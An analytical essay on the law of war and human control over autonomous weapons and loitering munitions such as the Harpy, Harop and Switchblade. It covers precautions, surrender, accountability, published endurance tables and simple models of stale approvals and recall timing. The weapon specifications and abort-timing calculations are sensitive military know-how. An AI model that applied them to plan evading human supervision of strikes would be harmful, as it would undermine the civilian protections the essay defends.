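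The duty to cancel fits this reading, since it applies only when someone learns of a problem and can still act. Some Tomahawk cruise missiles take about 100 minutes to reach a distant target, and whether anyone can cancel the attack during that time depends on the missile's design. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued in 2019 that human control matters under the law of war only as a way to achieve distinction, proportionality and precautions. On this view, a weapon that achieves them without a person watching complies with the law.

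The ICRC considers assessing possible strikes and issuing instructions before activation insufficient on their own, given the continuing duty to cancel an attack. Quéguiner writes that such instructions "can never be definite". The ICRC therefore wants designers to let users monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time or, where that is impossible, to build in a mechanism that makes it harmless.

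Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue in *Filling the Empty Box* that a state owes civilians a duty of care, which it can fulfil only through the people who act for it. If those people have no influence after launch, the state still has the duty but cannot fulfil it. They think advance approval may work for targets that planners have already located, but not for targets found during a search.

The first reading is right that Article 57 contains no general requirement to be able to recall a weapon. Such a requirement would outlaw most artillery. The ICRC says that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, which is one reason it wants a new treaty. But the comparison with artillery weakens when a munition searches for hours, because the approval is then sound only to the extent that the commander's forecast is accurate.

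The forecast for the border district is fairly credible because the munition searches for only one kind of radar, for one hour, during a curfew. Nobody could make the same forecast for a nine-hour search along a main road on a working day. So approval alone can satisfy Article 57 for some short, narrow missions, if no available alternative would better protect civilians. For longer missions among civilians, the commander will usually need someone who can reassess the situation and stop the weapon.

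### A soldier who surrenders after the approval

The law of war forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), including soldiers who surrender or are defenceless because of wounds or sickness. Suppose that at midnight a commander approves a munition that attacks people carrying rifles in a particular trench. At 00:40 a soldier climbs out, lays down his rifle and raises his hands. He was a lawful target when the commander approved the attack, but it is now unlawful to attack him.

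Software may not detect that a soldier has surrendered or been wounded. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a weapon and a soldier preparing to shoulder one might look similar to a sensor. States also have no single agreed signal of surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get help. A person watching could also misread these signs, but would at least have some idea of what they might mean.

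A commander who launches an autonomous munition knows that it might pick out a soldier after he has surrendered. A defender of advance approval could reply that a shell may also kill a soldier with raised hands, and that the gunners break no law if they did not know. That is fair for a single shell, but a shell does not select its target. According to the ICRC, using autonomous weapons may, depending on the circumstances, violate the ban on "denial of quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It thinks the risk is greatest with swarms, because they could repeatedly strike people who are already out of the fight. The charge would be harder to prove against a commander who sent one munition and accepted the risk that it would hit someone who had surrendered.

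The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating the law of war. It proposes banning weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact.

That would deal with the trench, but radars have crews too. If a radar's crew walk out with their hands up and leave it transmitting, the munition will still dive. Their surrender may also mean that the radar is no longer a military objective. An object is a military objective only while destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage, and destroying a radar that its crew are handing over may offer little.

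### Three roles for a human

Amoroso and Tamburrini would not leave this question to the commander's forecast. Each of their three purposes of human control gives people a role that the weapon cannot take over:

- *Fail-safe.* A person must be able to prevent a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. Image-recognition software can make bizarre mistakes that a human operator would easily spot.
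- *Accountability.* Someone must have enough control for a court to hold them responsible if the attack breaks the law.
- *Moral agency.* Decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property must come from a moral agent, and a machine is not one. This protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

The amount of control these roles require depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini set out their default and its possible exceptions as follows:

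| Use | Minimum human control |
|---|---|
| Any use without an agreed exception | A person chooses each target (levels one and two) |
| Targets that people selected during planning | A person confirms that nothing relevant has changed, then approves the attack (level three) |
| People, or vehicles and buildings with people inside, where no civilians are present | A person checks for anyone surrendering or wounded, then approves the attack (level three) |
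| Purely defensive systems | A person supervises and can veto an attack (level four) |

Their third category includes the armed sentry robots that South Korea has placed along its border with the North. Although there are no civilians there, they still want a person to approve each attack, because an enemy soldier might be surrendering. The radar mission fits none of the exceptions, since nobody has located the radars and people live nearby, so a person would have to choose each radar.

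In later work, they allow one narrow exception to the ban on relying on approval alone, for missions so limited in space and time that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to the operator. They say the exception does not cover Britain's Brimstone missile when it searches for targets inside a box that an operator has drawn. British rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow that mode, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modified version that let a person select the target with a laser.

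The three roles do not all have the same legal basis. The fail-safe role follows fairly directly from the duty to take precautions. The requirement for a moral agent goes beyond that duty, because Article 57 does not require a person to choose each individual who dies, and artillery crews often kill people they have never seen. The model therefore demands more than existing law does. It works better as a proposal for a new treaty, which is how Amoroso and Tamburrini present it.

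### "Mindful" control

Giving a person the right role achieves little if that person is not paying attention. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) argues that "meaningful" human control is too vague and passive a term, and proposes "mindful" human control instead. An operator could have "a kill-switch that you'll never touch" and still meet the formal requirements for meaningful control. Mindful operators are present and undistracted, and they notice when they are too tired or stressed to judge well or lack the information they need. Designers could encourage this with an interface that makes users check other sources for nearby civilians before they can approve an attack.

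Holland Michel concedes that it may be too late to change the diplomatic vocabulary, but suggests using mindfulness as a standard for investigating incidents. Investigators could ask whether the user was attentive, and whether they trusted the software uncritically or dismissed it blindly. These questions are also useful for examining approvals, because they would expose an officer who signed sixty orders in a shift, even though each signature might look valid on paper.

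However, an officer who considers the order very carefully at 01:45 still does not know about a family who arrive at 02:10. To be mindful of them, the officer would need to be watching when they arrived and able to act. The standard also fits fast defensive weapons badly. Holland Michel holds that nobody can rush a mindful act, but the crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond.

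### Who answers for a strike that nobody could stop

Suppose the munition detects a radar at 02:35, dives, and kills the family in the tent. Nobody could have stopped it by then, but someone may still be responsible, because people made several decisions earlier.

Quéguiner assigns responsibility along the whole chain. Intelligence services answer for unreliable information that leads to mistakes. Planners and commanders answer if they had good information but decided wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. Those who carry out the attack cannot excuse an unlawful act merely by pointing to their orders. So the answer in this case depends on what people knew and did before 02:35:

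- If an analyst had seen the tent at 02:20 and told nobody, the failure lies with the analyst, or with superiors who provided no way to pass on the warning.
- If the commander had a recallable munition but chose the other kind for convenience, the breach lies in the choice of weapon.
- If the engineers hid the fact that the munition often misreads its position, they bear much of the blame, and the commander may bear none.
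- If everyone took all feasible precautions and the family arrived unexpectedly, there may be no violation and nobody to punish, as when a carefully aimed shell kills someone who has just entered a building.

Breaking the law of war is not always a crime. An indiscriminate attack, for example, is a grave breach of the Protocol only if the attacker acts wilfully and knows the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. A careless commander who expected no civilians would probably not meet that test. The state could still be responsible for the violation, and the commander could face military discipline.

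Autonomous weapons make individual guilt harder to prove. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* quotes a warning that the people who program and deploy such a weapon may lack the necessary "knowledge or intent", because the machine selects its targets independently. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the result an accountability gap. Each person can plead that their role was limited and that the weapon behaved unexpectedly. Amoroso and Tamburrini think compensation from the state would not close the gap, because it repairs harm but does not punish individuals as criminal trials do.

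Advance approval can narrow this gap if the records kept on the ground show what the commander knew and which risks the commander accepted. The records should include the easily overlooked decision to launch a weapon that nobody could stop. Whoever made that decision should have to explain why a weapon they could stop would not have been adequate.

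## How an approval goes out of date while a weapon loiters

The commander chose to let the munition search the border district for one hour, but some radar-hunting munitions can stay in the air for nine. If one of those were launched at midnight, it could still be searching at half past eight, long after the curfew ends, when children are on the roads to school. The approval would rest on a photograph taken in the dark, and it would be out of date even if everyone involved had done their job properly.

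### Why the first loitering munitions hunted radars

Crews launch loitering munitions from canisters on trucks or ships, and soldiers carry the smallest types in launch tubes. Some types send video to an operator with a laptop or tablet, who picks the target. Others have only a radio receiver that detects radar signals.

*Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (Gettinger, 2023) lists American and German designs from as early as the 1970s. The best-known early type is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars.

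Radars suited the technology of the time because they have to transmit to work, and an attacker can use the transmissions to locate and identify them. The Harpy therefore did not need a camera or software to interpret images. Many radars also move around on trucks. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) quote a description of the early munitions as weapons to "hit targets that you know are there, but not exactly where".

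A radar crew can also switch off their radar. An ordinary missile that homes in on the signal may then lose its target. Unlike that missile, a loitering munition can wait for the signal to return. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which closely resembles the Harpy, can fly on for more than 500 kilometres after losing a signal in case the radar starts up again, according to officials at the institute that makes it. If the crew keep the radar off the whole time, the attacker still benefits, because the radar cannot then guide missiles at aircraft.

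IAI uses the same idea in a smaller model, the Mini Harpy. In Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, an IAI executive says the weapon waits in the air for targets that "'blink' for a few seconds at a time" and then attacks within seconds.

### Endurance, range and warhead

Published endurance figures for the same weapon can differ. The Harop is a larger relative of the Harpy, with a camera and an operator. An older trade report, Flight International's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*, lists its endurance as six hours, while IAI's brochure *HAROP* (October 2025) lists nine.

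Sources differ more on how long the Harpy can fly. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the same month, contains no performance figures, but Palladyne AI's *HARPY*, a sales page from another company that offers the weapon, lists missions of up to nine hours. Gettinger and Holland Michel's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) gives the original Harpy only two hours and a 32 kg warhead, and gives nine hours to a newer version, the Harpy NG, with a warhead about half as heavy. Palladyne AI's figure is therefore probably for the Harpy NG.

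The Mini Harpy's advertised endurance has fallen. Janes reported two hours when IAI announced the weapon in 2019. A current IAI brochure, *Mini HARPY* (2025), gives one hour, while IAI says "at least 80 minutes" on its website.

| Munition | Endurance | Range | Warhead or payload | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream C (Estonia) | 10 hours | 150 km | 10 kg | Gettinger |
| Harop (Israel) | 9 hours | 200 km | 23 kg | IAI for endurance, Gettinger for the rest |
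| Harpy NG (Israel) | 9 hours | 200 km | 16 kg | Gettinger |
| Shadow-50 (United Arab Emirates) | 9 hours | 295 km | 50 kg | Gettinger |
| Mini Harpy (Israel) | 1 hour | 100 km | 7 kg | IAI |
| Lancet-3 (Russia) | about 35 minutes | 40 km | 3 kg | Gettinger |
| Switchblade 300 (United States) | 15 minutes | 10 km | 0.5 kg | Gettinger |

Bode and Watts describe the Harpy's 200 kilometres as its communication range. Fuel cannot limit the larger Israeli types to that distance, because an aircraft that flies for nine hours at only 100 km/h covers 900 kilometres. A munition that needs no instructions after launch could fly much further than 200 kilometres.

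### Bode and Watts's study of 24 munitions

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, compiled a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions from ten countries to study how such weapons have affected human control in practice. Eight are Israeli, four are American, and the rest come from newer producers such as Turkey, China, Russia and Poland. The catalogue includes weapons that armies have used in combat and a few that never entered service. Bode and Watts left out Iran's Shahed-136, partly because it flies to coordinates its crew enters beforehand and may not count as a loitering munition.

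The researchers used public sources, preferring documents from manufacturers and defence ministries and filling gaps with trade journals, other researchers' catalogues and social media posts. Native speakers helped with the Chinese and Russian material.

Makers advertise most of the 24 weapons as having a human in the loop. All 24 appear able to do at least some of their own navigation, and at least eight appear to have software that recognises targets or objects. Bode and Watts conclude that makers broadly accept the principle of direct human control over each attack, but that the weapons seem to have a latent ability to find and strike targets without it. They worry that control may become "more nominal than meaningful" as the machine does more of the work and the operator merely agrees.

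They also found that a majority of the 24 have an abort or "wave-off" function, at least according to the makers or other published descriptions. Their example is a civilian who enters the area after the munition has detected a target but before the operator authorises the strike. In that case the operator only has to withhold permission. Some makers say the operator can intervene even later. IAI, for example, has said that the Mini Harpy's operator keeps control "up to the last moment" and can stop an attack at any stage, though how late a command can arrive depends on the radio link and the speed of the dive.

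The Harpy's abort function works without human involvement. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, report that the munition breaks off its attack if the radar shuts down, then goes back to circling. The function responds only to the loss of the radar signal, so it would not stop the dive if a bus pulled up beside a radar that was still transmitting. The word "abort" in a sales brochure may therefore refer to either a human veto or an automatic homing rule like the Harpy's.

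All of this is much better evidence of what companies sell than of how soldiers use the weapons. Bode and Watts never saw the weapons in use, and they warn that makers may play up autonomy to customers and play it down before the United Nations. The Turkish company STM, for example, had advertised its Kargu-2 munition as having "both autonomous and manual modes". Bode and Watts report that after a UN panel suggested in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it without supervision, the company replied that an operator performs its missions in full. An outsider cannot tell from the marketing which account is right.

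### When waiting helps

Time in the air can also be useful. Gettinger and Holland Michel point out that users of a weapon that can circle are able to watch a possible target for a long time before they strike, which could help them tell fighters from civilians better than they could with a mortar or a rocket. A mortar crew has to decide based on what it knows when it fires.

This argument holds for a Harop whose operator is studying the video. After three hours, that operator may know far more about the farmhouse beside the radar than anyone did at launch. The argument does not apply to a Harpy, which has no camera. Its endurance is a hazard, because three hours of circling provide no new information about the farmhouse while the information behind the approval gets older.

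Most real arrangements will fall between these two. The Polish maker of the Warmate munition says one operator can effectively control ten at once. An operator who watches each video feed for a minute in turn sees any particular street for one minute in ten, and may be slow to notice changes there.

The temptation to accept a doubtful target also grows during the flight, and is strongest when the approval is oldest. Armies do not normally get a loitering munition back, so when the fuel runs low the crew will lose it whether or not it hits anything. Watts and Bode report that planners can program the Harpy NG to attack a secondary target if it cannot find the main one. A commander who uses this option has to judge at the start what will be near the second target many hours later.

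### How much ground a search covers

Bode and Watts quote Article 36's view that a larger area and a longer duration reduce predictability, and with it human control. The two simple models below make this more precise, using illustrative numbers that don't describe any particular weapon or place.

The first model estimates how much ground the munition searches:

area searched = sensor width × speed × time

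A munition that searches a strip 2 km wide at 150 km/h covers 300 square kilometres in one hour and 1,800 in six. The six-hour area is larger than Greater London and about eleven times the search box of LOCAAS, a munition that Pentagon leaders declined to field.

A larger area contains more things that the software could mistake for a target, so even a weapon that rarely makes mistakes has more chances to make one. Suppose there is one civilian weather radar that could confuse the software for every 600 square kilometres. On average, a six-hour search will pass three of them, while one-hour searches will pass one every two missions.

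The model assumes that the munition always flies over new ground. It leaves out the time spent reaching the area, hills that block the view, and targets that the sensor misses. It also suits a camera better than a radio receiver, which may pick up a strong signal from much more than a kilometre to either side.

Planners can draw a boundary so that a longer flight doesn't mean a larger search area. The original rectangle in the border district measured 12 by 8 kilometres, or 96 square kilometres, and this munition would sweep it in about 19 minutes. In six hours it would sweep the same farmland nearly nineteen times, and people may arrive between passes.

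### How quickly the approved facts expire

The second model deals with those arrivals. Suppose that a relevant change happens in the district once every 12 hours on average. A change is relevant if it would have led the commander to refuse the mission or redraw its limits, as when families put up tents or a radar crew parks beside a clinic. If such changes are equally likely at any moment, then

chance that the approved facts still hold = exp(−t/12)

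where *t* is the number of hours since somebody last checked the facts, and exp is the exponential function, which also describes radioactive decay. Each hour removes about 8% of whatever chance was left. After half an hour the facts still hold with a probability of about 96%, and after one hour 92%. After six hours the figure is 61%, and after nine hours 47%, which is slightly worse than a coin toss.

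An approval's age is measured from the last check of the facts behind it. In the invented mission, the last photograph was taken at 01:40 and the munition dived at 02:35, so the facts were 55 minutes old and had a 93% chance of still being right. The family pitched their tent at 02:10, so this was one of the 7% of cases in which the facts had changed. For the same reason, a munition that needs an hour to reach a distant search area arrives with its approval already an hour old.

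Planners would have to estimate the 12-hour figure from experience. If analysts reviewed 60 hours of night-time surveillance of similar farmland and counted five relevant changes, they would estimate an average of one every 12 hours, though five events are too few for much confidence.

The model's least realistic assumption is that changes happen at a steady rate. Very little may happen in the district until 05:00, when the curfew ends and hundreds of people leave their houses at once. Changes also cause one another. The first explosion of the night may send families onto the roads and radar crews to new positions, so an approval for several strikes could go out of date fastest just after the first strike.

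The model also treats every change as permanent, although a bus may stop for two minutes and drive on. It does not account for distance either. A new tent ten kilometres from the radar makes the commander's picture of the district wrong, but a strike on the radar would not endanger anyone in the tent. The 39% chance of a change within six hours is therefore much higher than the chance that a strike kills someone the commander did not know was there.

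By contrast, one omission makes the formula's figure too high. The formula gives 100% at the moment of the check, which assumes the commander's information was perfect. If that information had only a 90% chance of being right, the figure after six hours would be 0.90 × 0.61, or about 55%.

### Shorter searches, smaller areas and fresh checks

The same model can compare ways of keeping an approval up to date. It gives both the chance that the facts still hold at the end of the search and the average time the munition spends searching after they have changed. For a search of *T* hours with no further check, that average is *T* − 12 × (1 − exp(−*T*/12)) hours, the length of the search minus the average time searched before the first change.

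| Plan | Chance the facts still hold at the end | Average time searching on outdated facts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | under 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 92% | 2 minutes |
| 6 hours | 61% | 77 minutes |
| 9 hours | 47% | 160 minutes |
| 6 hours in half the area | 78% | 41 minutes |
| 6 hours with a fresh check every hour | 92% just before each check | 12 minutes |

Shortening the search reduces the time spent searching on outdated facts more than proportionally. A munition that searches for six hours instead of one spends about thirty times as long searching on outdated facts, because an early change leaves them outdated for the rest of the search.

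If changes are spread evenly across the district, halving the area halves their rate, to one every 24 hours. An approval for six hours in half the district is then as reliable as one for three hours in the whole district. Planners can make the approval more reliable still by excluding the part where most people live, as the commander did with the strip beside the canal.

The last row shows re-authorisation, in which an officer checks current surveillance every hour and ends the mission if anything relevant has changed. The chance of a change within six hours is still 39%, but the mission now ends at the first check after a change, so the average time it runs on outdated facts falls from 77 minutes to 12. The 12-minute figure assumes that the officer notices every change.

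Short searches are much safer, but an enemy can adapt to them. A radar crew who learn that the munitions overhead stop searching after an hour can switch off their radar for an hour and then carry on. These weapons were built to outlast the crew, and a very short limit loses much of that advantage. Re-authorisation keeps more of it, because the munition can stay up for six hours while no approval has to last longer than one.

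### Warships, radars and whatever is near them

A defender of long missions could object that the facts about a warship stay true for much longer than 12 hours, since it will still be a warship next month. An active military radar, the Harpy's intended target, is nearly as stable. The ICRC's category of objects that are military by nature rests on the same observation, and Bode and Watts would limit autonomous weapons to targets in that category.

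In the model, an approval goes out of date slowly when the fact it depends on rarely changes. If a radar's military status changes once every 30 days on average, the chance that it stays the same for six hours is exp(−6/720), or about 99%. A six-hour-old approval is therefore almost as good as a new one on the question of whether the radar is still military.

The commander's approval also depended on the surroundings, which change at their own rate. If something relevant happens near the possible targets every 12 hours on average, the probability that both the radar and its surroundings are still as approved after six hours is 0.99 × 0.61, or about 60%. The radar's stability makes hardly any difference, because nearly all the risk comes from changes around it.

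Mobile radars make this worse. Loitering munitions are useful against these radars because the radars move, but a radar that remains a military target as it moves may end up near different people and buildings. At 02:00 it may be in an empty field and at 04:00 in a village, transmitting the same signal. The Harpy would recognise the radar in both places but could not tell the field from the village.

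The case for advance approval is strongest on the open sea. If a relevant change near an enemy ship happens only once in ten days, the combined chance that the approval still holds after six hours is about 97%. But a ship making 20 knots covers more than 200 kilometres in that time, and it may tie up near a ferry in a harbour or stop to pick up survivors of a shipwreck. An area limit that keeps the munition well away from ports deals with the harbour, but somebody has to see what the ship is doing to know that it has stopped for survivors.

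The industry has meanwhile moved towards targets less stable than radars. By Bode and Watts's count, 14 of the 24 munitions have target profiles for attacking people, and makers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. In an early report of combat use, Armenia's defence ministry said in April 2016 that an Azerbaijani drone, apparently a Harop, had hit a bus full of volunteers in Nagorno-Karabakh and killed seven, according to Gettinger and Holland Michel. If the passengers were fighters, the bus may have been a lawful target, but perhaps only for that journey, because its next passengers could have been civilians.

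Munitions for attacking people usually have less endurance, between 15 minutes and six hours in Bode and Watts's sample, but places full of people also change faster. If something relevant happens in a busy street every 15 minutes on average, the approved facts have a 37% chance of still being true at the end of a 15-minute flight. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance was 47% for a nine-hour search over quiet farmland. A treaty that limited every unsupervised search to one hour would therefore be stricter than necessary on the open sea and far too loose in a town.

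## How a recall works and where it fails

A person who learns that an approval is out of date can still prevent the strike if a recall command reaches the weapon in time. In the border district, the family pitched their tent at 02:10 and the munition dived at 02:35, which left 25 minutes for a recall. Suppose that a new photograph reaches an analyst at 02:20. The analyst takes three minutes to find the tent and two more to reach the duty officer by telephone. The officer takes five minutes to check the photograph and decide on a recall, and the crew take one minute to send the command. The munition turns away at 02:31, four minutes before it would have dived. If the photograph had arrived five minutes later, the command would have gone out at 02:36, when the munition was already diving.

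By then the crew could only have tried to abort the dive. A recall can often take minutes, but an abort has to work within seconds. An abort also stops only one attack and leaves the munition in the air. If the crew abort a dive because a bus has stopped beside the radar, the munition may circle and select the same radar again, so they must recall it or be ready to abort a second time.

### From the first warning to the weapon's response

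For a recall to work, someone has to learn of the problem, decide to stop the mission and send a command, and the weapon has to accept the command and act on it. If each of these five steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the recall would work only about 77% of the time.

The warning may come from the munition's own camera, another drone, an informant or a headquarters that has just heard of a ceasefire. Someone then has to interpret it. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper about an interface for supervising drone fleets, distinguishes three levels of awareness: perceiving what matters, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An analyst who notices a pale rectangle in a field still has to recognise it as a tent and realise that the munition may soon attack a radar beside it.

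A fault in a complicated machine can take a long time to understand. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was shut, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. A repair tag covered one indicator light, and another light had failed. If a munition's navigation failed, its crew could have the same difficulty, because their screen might show it inside the permitted area while it drifted towards a village.

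Someone with the authority to order a recall has to make the decision. In the border district, seven of the eleven minutes between the photograph and the recall were spent reaching the duty officer and waiting for a decision. An army could save most of that time by letting the analyst send the command. A mistaken recall usually means losing one munition, which is a good argument for making a mission easier to stop than to start. But it can also leave a radar intact that might help shoot down one of the aircraft due to cross at 05:00.

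To send the recall command, the crew need a working transmitter and an open path to the munition. Hills or the enemy can block the signal, and the enemy in Ukraine have become skilled at doing so, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms*. Sometimes the attackers cut the link themselves. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a reported test in which ten Ukrainian drones cut their own communications, searched for targets and attacked. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. If it is accurate, nobody could have recalled those drones after they cut the link.

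Recalling a distant weapon is harder than stopping a warship's automatic guns, which sailors control through cables and can shut off by cutting the power by hand. Scharre considers this physical access an important safeguard, because someone supervising a weapon remotely has to rely on software and communications that may fail together.

The munition must also check that the command is genuine, because an enemy might forge one. This check can fail if the crew load outdated codes or the munition's clock has drifted. It also helps if the munition sends a reply. Without one, the crew cannot tell whether the munition has turned away or never received the command, so they may not know whether to send the command again, warn people on the ground or keep friendly aircraft out.

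### Bringing a weapon home or getting rid of it

A weapon is easiest to recall before it leaves the aircraft. In *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That* (2015), Mike Pietrucha, a US Air Force colonel who flew in the 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, describes a mission on which crews found a private car and a busload of nuns at their target and brought their weapons home. On the same mission, the four aircraft he was leading had already released their weapons when the crews found a church in their sights, and they had to steer the weapons somewhere else.

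A reusable drone can also return after launch if it has enough fuel. Suppose a drone with nine hours of fuel flies at 150 km/h and searches an area 200 kilometres from its base. It needs 80 minutes to get there and 80 to get back. The crew can bring it home at any time during the first six hours and 20 minutes of its search, but if they let it stay longer, it will run out of fuel on the way back. To keep this option, a commander has to give up the last 80 minutes of possible searching.

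Most loitering munitions are expendable, and crews may have no safe way to land one with a live warhead, so recalling one usually means deciding where to destroy it. The War Zone's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* lists several options for a long-range attack drone that finds no target: return for reuse, divert to a fixed target chosen before launch, or destroy itself. Diverting is a poor form of recall during a ceasefire because the drone would still carry out an attack.

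The planners therefore need to choose a disposal area as carefully as a target area. A marsh or a stretch of sea would do if nobody is there, but the photograph of the marsh, like that of the farmland, may be too old to show whether anyone is there now. They also have to choose between detonating the warhead and disarming it. Detonating it over empty ground leaves less explosive behind, while a disarmed munition can still injure someone when it falls and may leave explosives in a field for someone to find later.

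### Wave-off functions and two-way data links

The best-known abort function belongs to Switchblade, a family of loitering munitions that small teams of American soldiers can carry and launch. The manufacturer, AeroVironment, calls the function a "wave-off". According to the press release *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020), the operator can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact" and later order the munition to attack again. Bode and Watts found similar functions advertised for most of the 24 munitions they studied.

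The company does not specify how many seconds, and the difference between two and eight would change the outcome in many cases. The current version of the smallest model, the Switchblade 300 Block 20, still has the function. Defense Aerospace's *AeroVironment Expands Switchblade Family with 400, 300 Block 20 Upgrades* gives that model an endurance of more than 20 minutes and a range of 25 to 30 kilometres with an extended antenna.

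Larger models can receive commands from further away. AeroVironment advertises a control range of more than 100 kilometres for the Switchblade 600 Block 2 when one crew hands control to another or a second radio relays the signal. In September 2025 the company announced in *AV Switchblade 600 Loitering Munition System Achieves Pivotal Milestone* that a Reaper drone had launched a Switchblade 600 in flight for the first time, using satellite communications to launch it, control it and relay its signals.

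Some cruise missiles also have two-way data links. According to The War Zone, an aircraft crew can guide the SLAM-ER until impact if they carry a data-link pod and stay in the missile's line of sight. Another aircraft in a suitable position can take over from the one that launched it. Newer Tomahawks send images and other data by satellite, so their controllers can be much further away. Both missiles can complete an attack without human guidance, so a strike may still go ahead if the operator never receives the images or never looks at them.

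People can stop a weapon without steering it. Scharre gives the example of a satellite-guided bomb, which finds its own way to the coordinates. If the bomb had a data link and the crew could see the target just before impact, they could call off the attack.

### The time test

An abort succeeds only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to send + time to manoeuvre < time left before impact

Suppose a munition dives straight down at a radar from 1,000 metres at 100 metres per second, which takes 10 seconds. A bus pulls up beside the radar just as the dive begins. The operator takes four seconds to notice the bus and four to decide, the command takes one second to arrive, and the munition takes two to swerve clear. The recall would take 11 seconds in total, so the munition hits one second before it could have swerved clear.

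A recall command must arrive early enough for the munition to swerve before impact. This munition needs two seconds to swerve, so the command must arrive by the eighth second to prevent the strike. The operator's command would be too late because it would arrive at the ninth.

Small changes can reverse the result. At an angle of 45 degrees, the same munition travels about 1,400 metres to the ground in 14 seconds, which leaves three seconds to spare. A standing instruction to break off whenever a civilian vehicle appears might cut the decision time from four seconds to one. But the calculation assumes that the bus arrives at the start of the dive. If it arrives three seconds later, the operator has three seconds less, regardless of the quality of the radio.

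A munition's speed matters just as much. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists the maximum speeds of several munitions that Azerbaijan owns. The table applies the same 11 seconds to three of them, assuming each dives vertically at its maximum speed, though real dives may be faster or slower.

| Munition | Maximum speed | Time to dive 1,000 m | Minimum height for an 11-second abort |
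|---|---|---|---|
| Harop | 416 km/h | 9 seconds | 1,270 m |
| SkyStriker | 185 km/h | 19 seconds | 565 m |
| Kargu | 72 km/h | 50 seconds | 220 m |

Real crews have come close to these limits. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130, a guided bomb with an infrared camera that an officer in the aircraft steers by remote control. Pietrucha, who later watched the recording, reports that the picture became clear 12 seconds before impact. The crew first thought they could see a tower, then realised that it was a church, and with three seconds left the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. (This may be the episode that Quéguiner cites, although in that version the weapon ends up in some woods.)

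The crew needed nine seconds even though they were already watching the screen and had only one weapon to think about. They were also close enough for the controls to respond almost at once. Pietrucha, who argues for keeping people in cockpits, writes that remotely piloted aircraft can have a delay of up to three seconds, which would have used up all the time the crew had left. Delays need not be that long, but the example shows that even a short one can make an abort come too late.

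### Losing the signal near the ground

The time test assumes that the operator can reach the munition throughout the dive. A munition far from its operator may lose the signal on the way down, because the curve of the Earth gets in the way. Over flat ground, a common estimate of the maximum distance is

distance in kilometres = 4.1 × (√antenna height + √munition height)

with both heights in metres. An operator with an antenna on a 10-metre mast can reach a munition 100 kilometres away while it circles at 1,000 metres, but loses it at about 450 metres. In the dive above, that happens after five and a half seconds. The point of no return therefore moves forward from the eighth second to the middle of the sixth. The video may stop then too, so the operator would not see a bus that arrived in the last four and a half seconds.

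At 50 kilometres, the same signal lasts until the munition is about 80 metres above the ground. Hills and buildings can block the signal much earlier than the formula predicts. The War Zone puts the practical limit for line-of-sight control at around a dozen miles in many cases and usually far less. A relay drone circling at 3,000 metres could in principle keep contact with a diving munition more than 200 kilometres away, but the enemy may shoot down the drone or its radio may fail.

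Designers have partly addressed signal loss by letting weapons such as the Switchblade fly themselves to a target that a person has chosen. A Switchblade can therefore still hit if the signal fails near the ground, but the operator can't wave it off without that signal.

### What long endurance adds and takes away

Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars but flies for only about four and a half minutes. If a HARM had been in the air when the photograph reached the analyst, it would have landed before the analyst finished telling the duty officer about the tent. By Scharre's figures, the Harpy can fly for more than two and a half hours, which would leave plenty of time to recall it if the enemy did not block the signal and the munition could accept the command. If a hill blocks the radio for ten minutes during this long flight, the crew can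 try again when the munition circles back, but they cannot do this during a dive.

The same long flight makes a recall more likely to be needed. If a relevant change happens in the district every 12 hours on average, as in the earlier model, the chance of one is 0.6% during the HARM's flight and 19% during the Harpy's two and a half hours. Yet Scharre notes that a Harpy already in the air may be impossible to recall, in which case its users could only decide not to launch more.

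To be able to recall a munition at any point in a long flight, operators have to stay alert for hours and keep a link open over the whole search area. A nine-hour search might need three operators working three-hour shifts, and at either of the two handovers someone could forget to mention a clinic that opened last week. A safe hour also makes operators expect the next one to be safe, although they may need to act only once during the night, for ten seconds.

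Some researchers are trying to detect when a supervisor can no longer keep up. ZME Science describes a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which people directed large swarms of robots while software tracked their heart rate, posture and speech for signs of overload. Such a warning would be useful if a rested colleague were ready to take over.

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a faulty system could do before somebody corrects it. It depends on the weapon's power, speed, reach and ammunition, and on the delay before anyone intervenes. A faulty loitering munition can hit only one wrong target, but ten with the same software may all make the same mistake. If the crew can recall them, it might stop the other nine after the first wrong strike. Without a recall, the crew may know exactly what is going wrong and still be unable to stop the remaining attacks.

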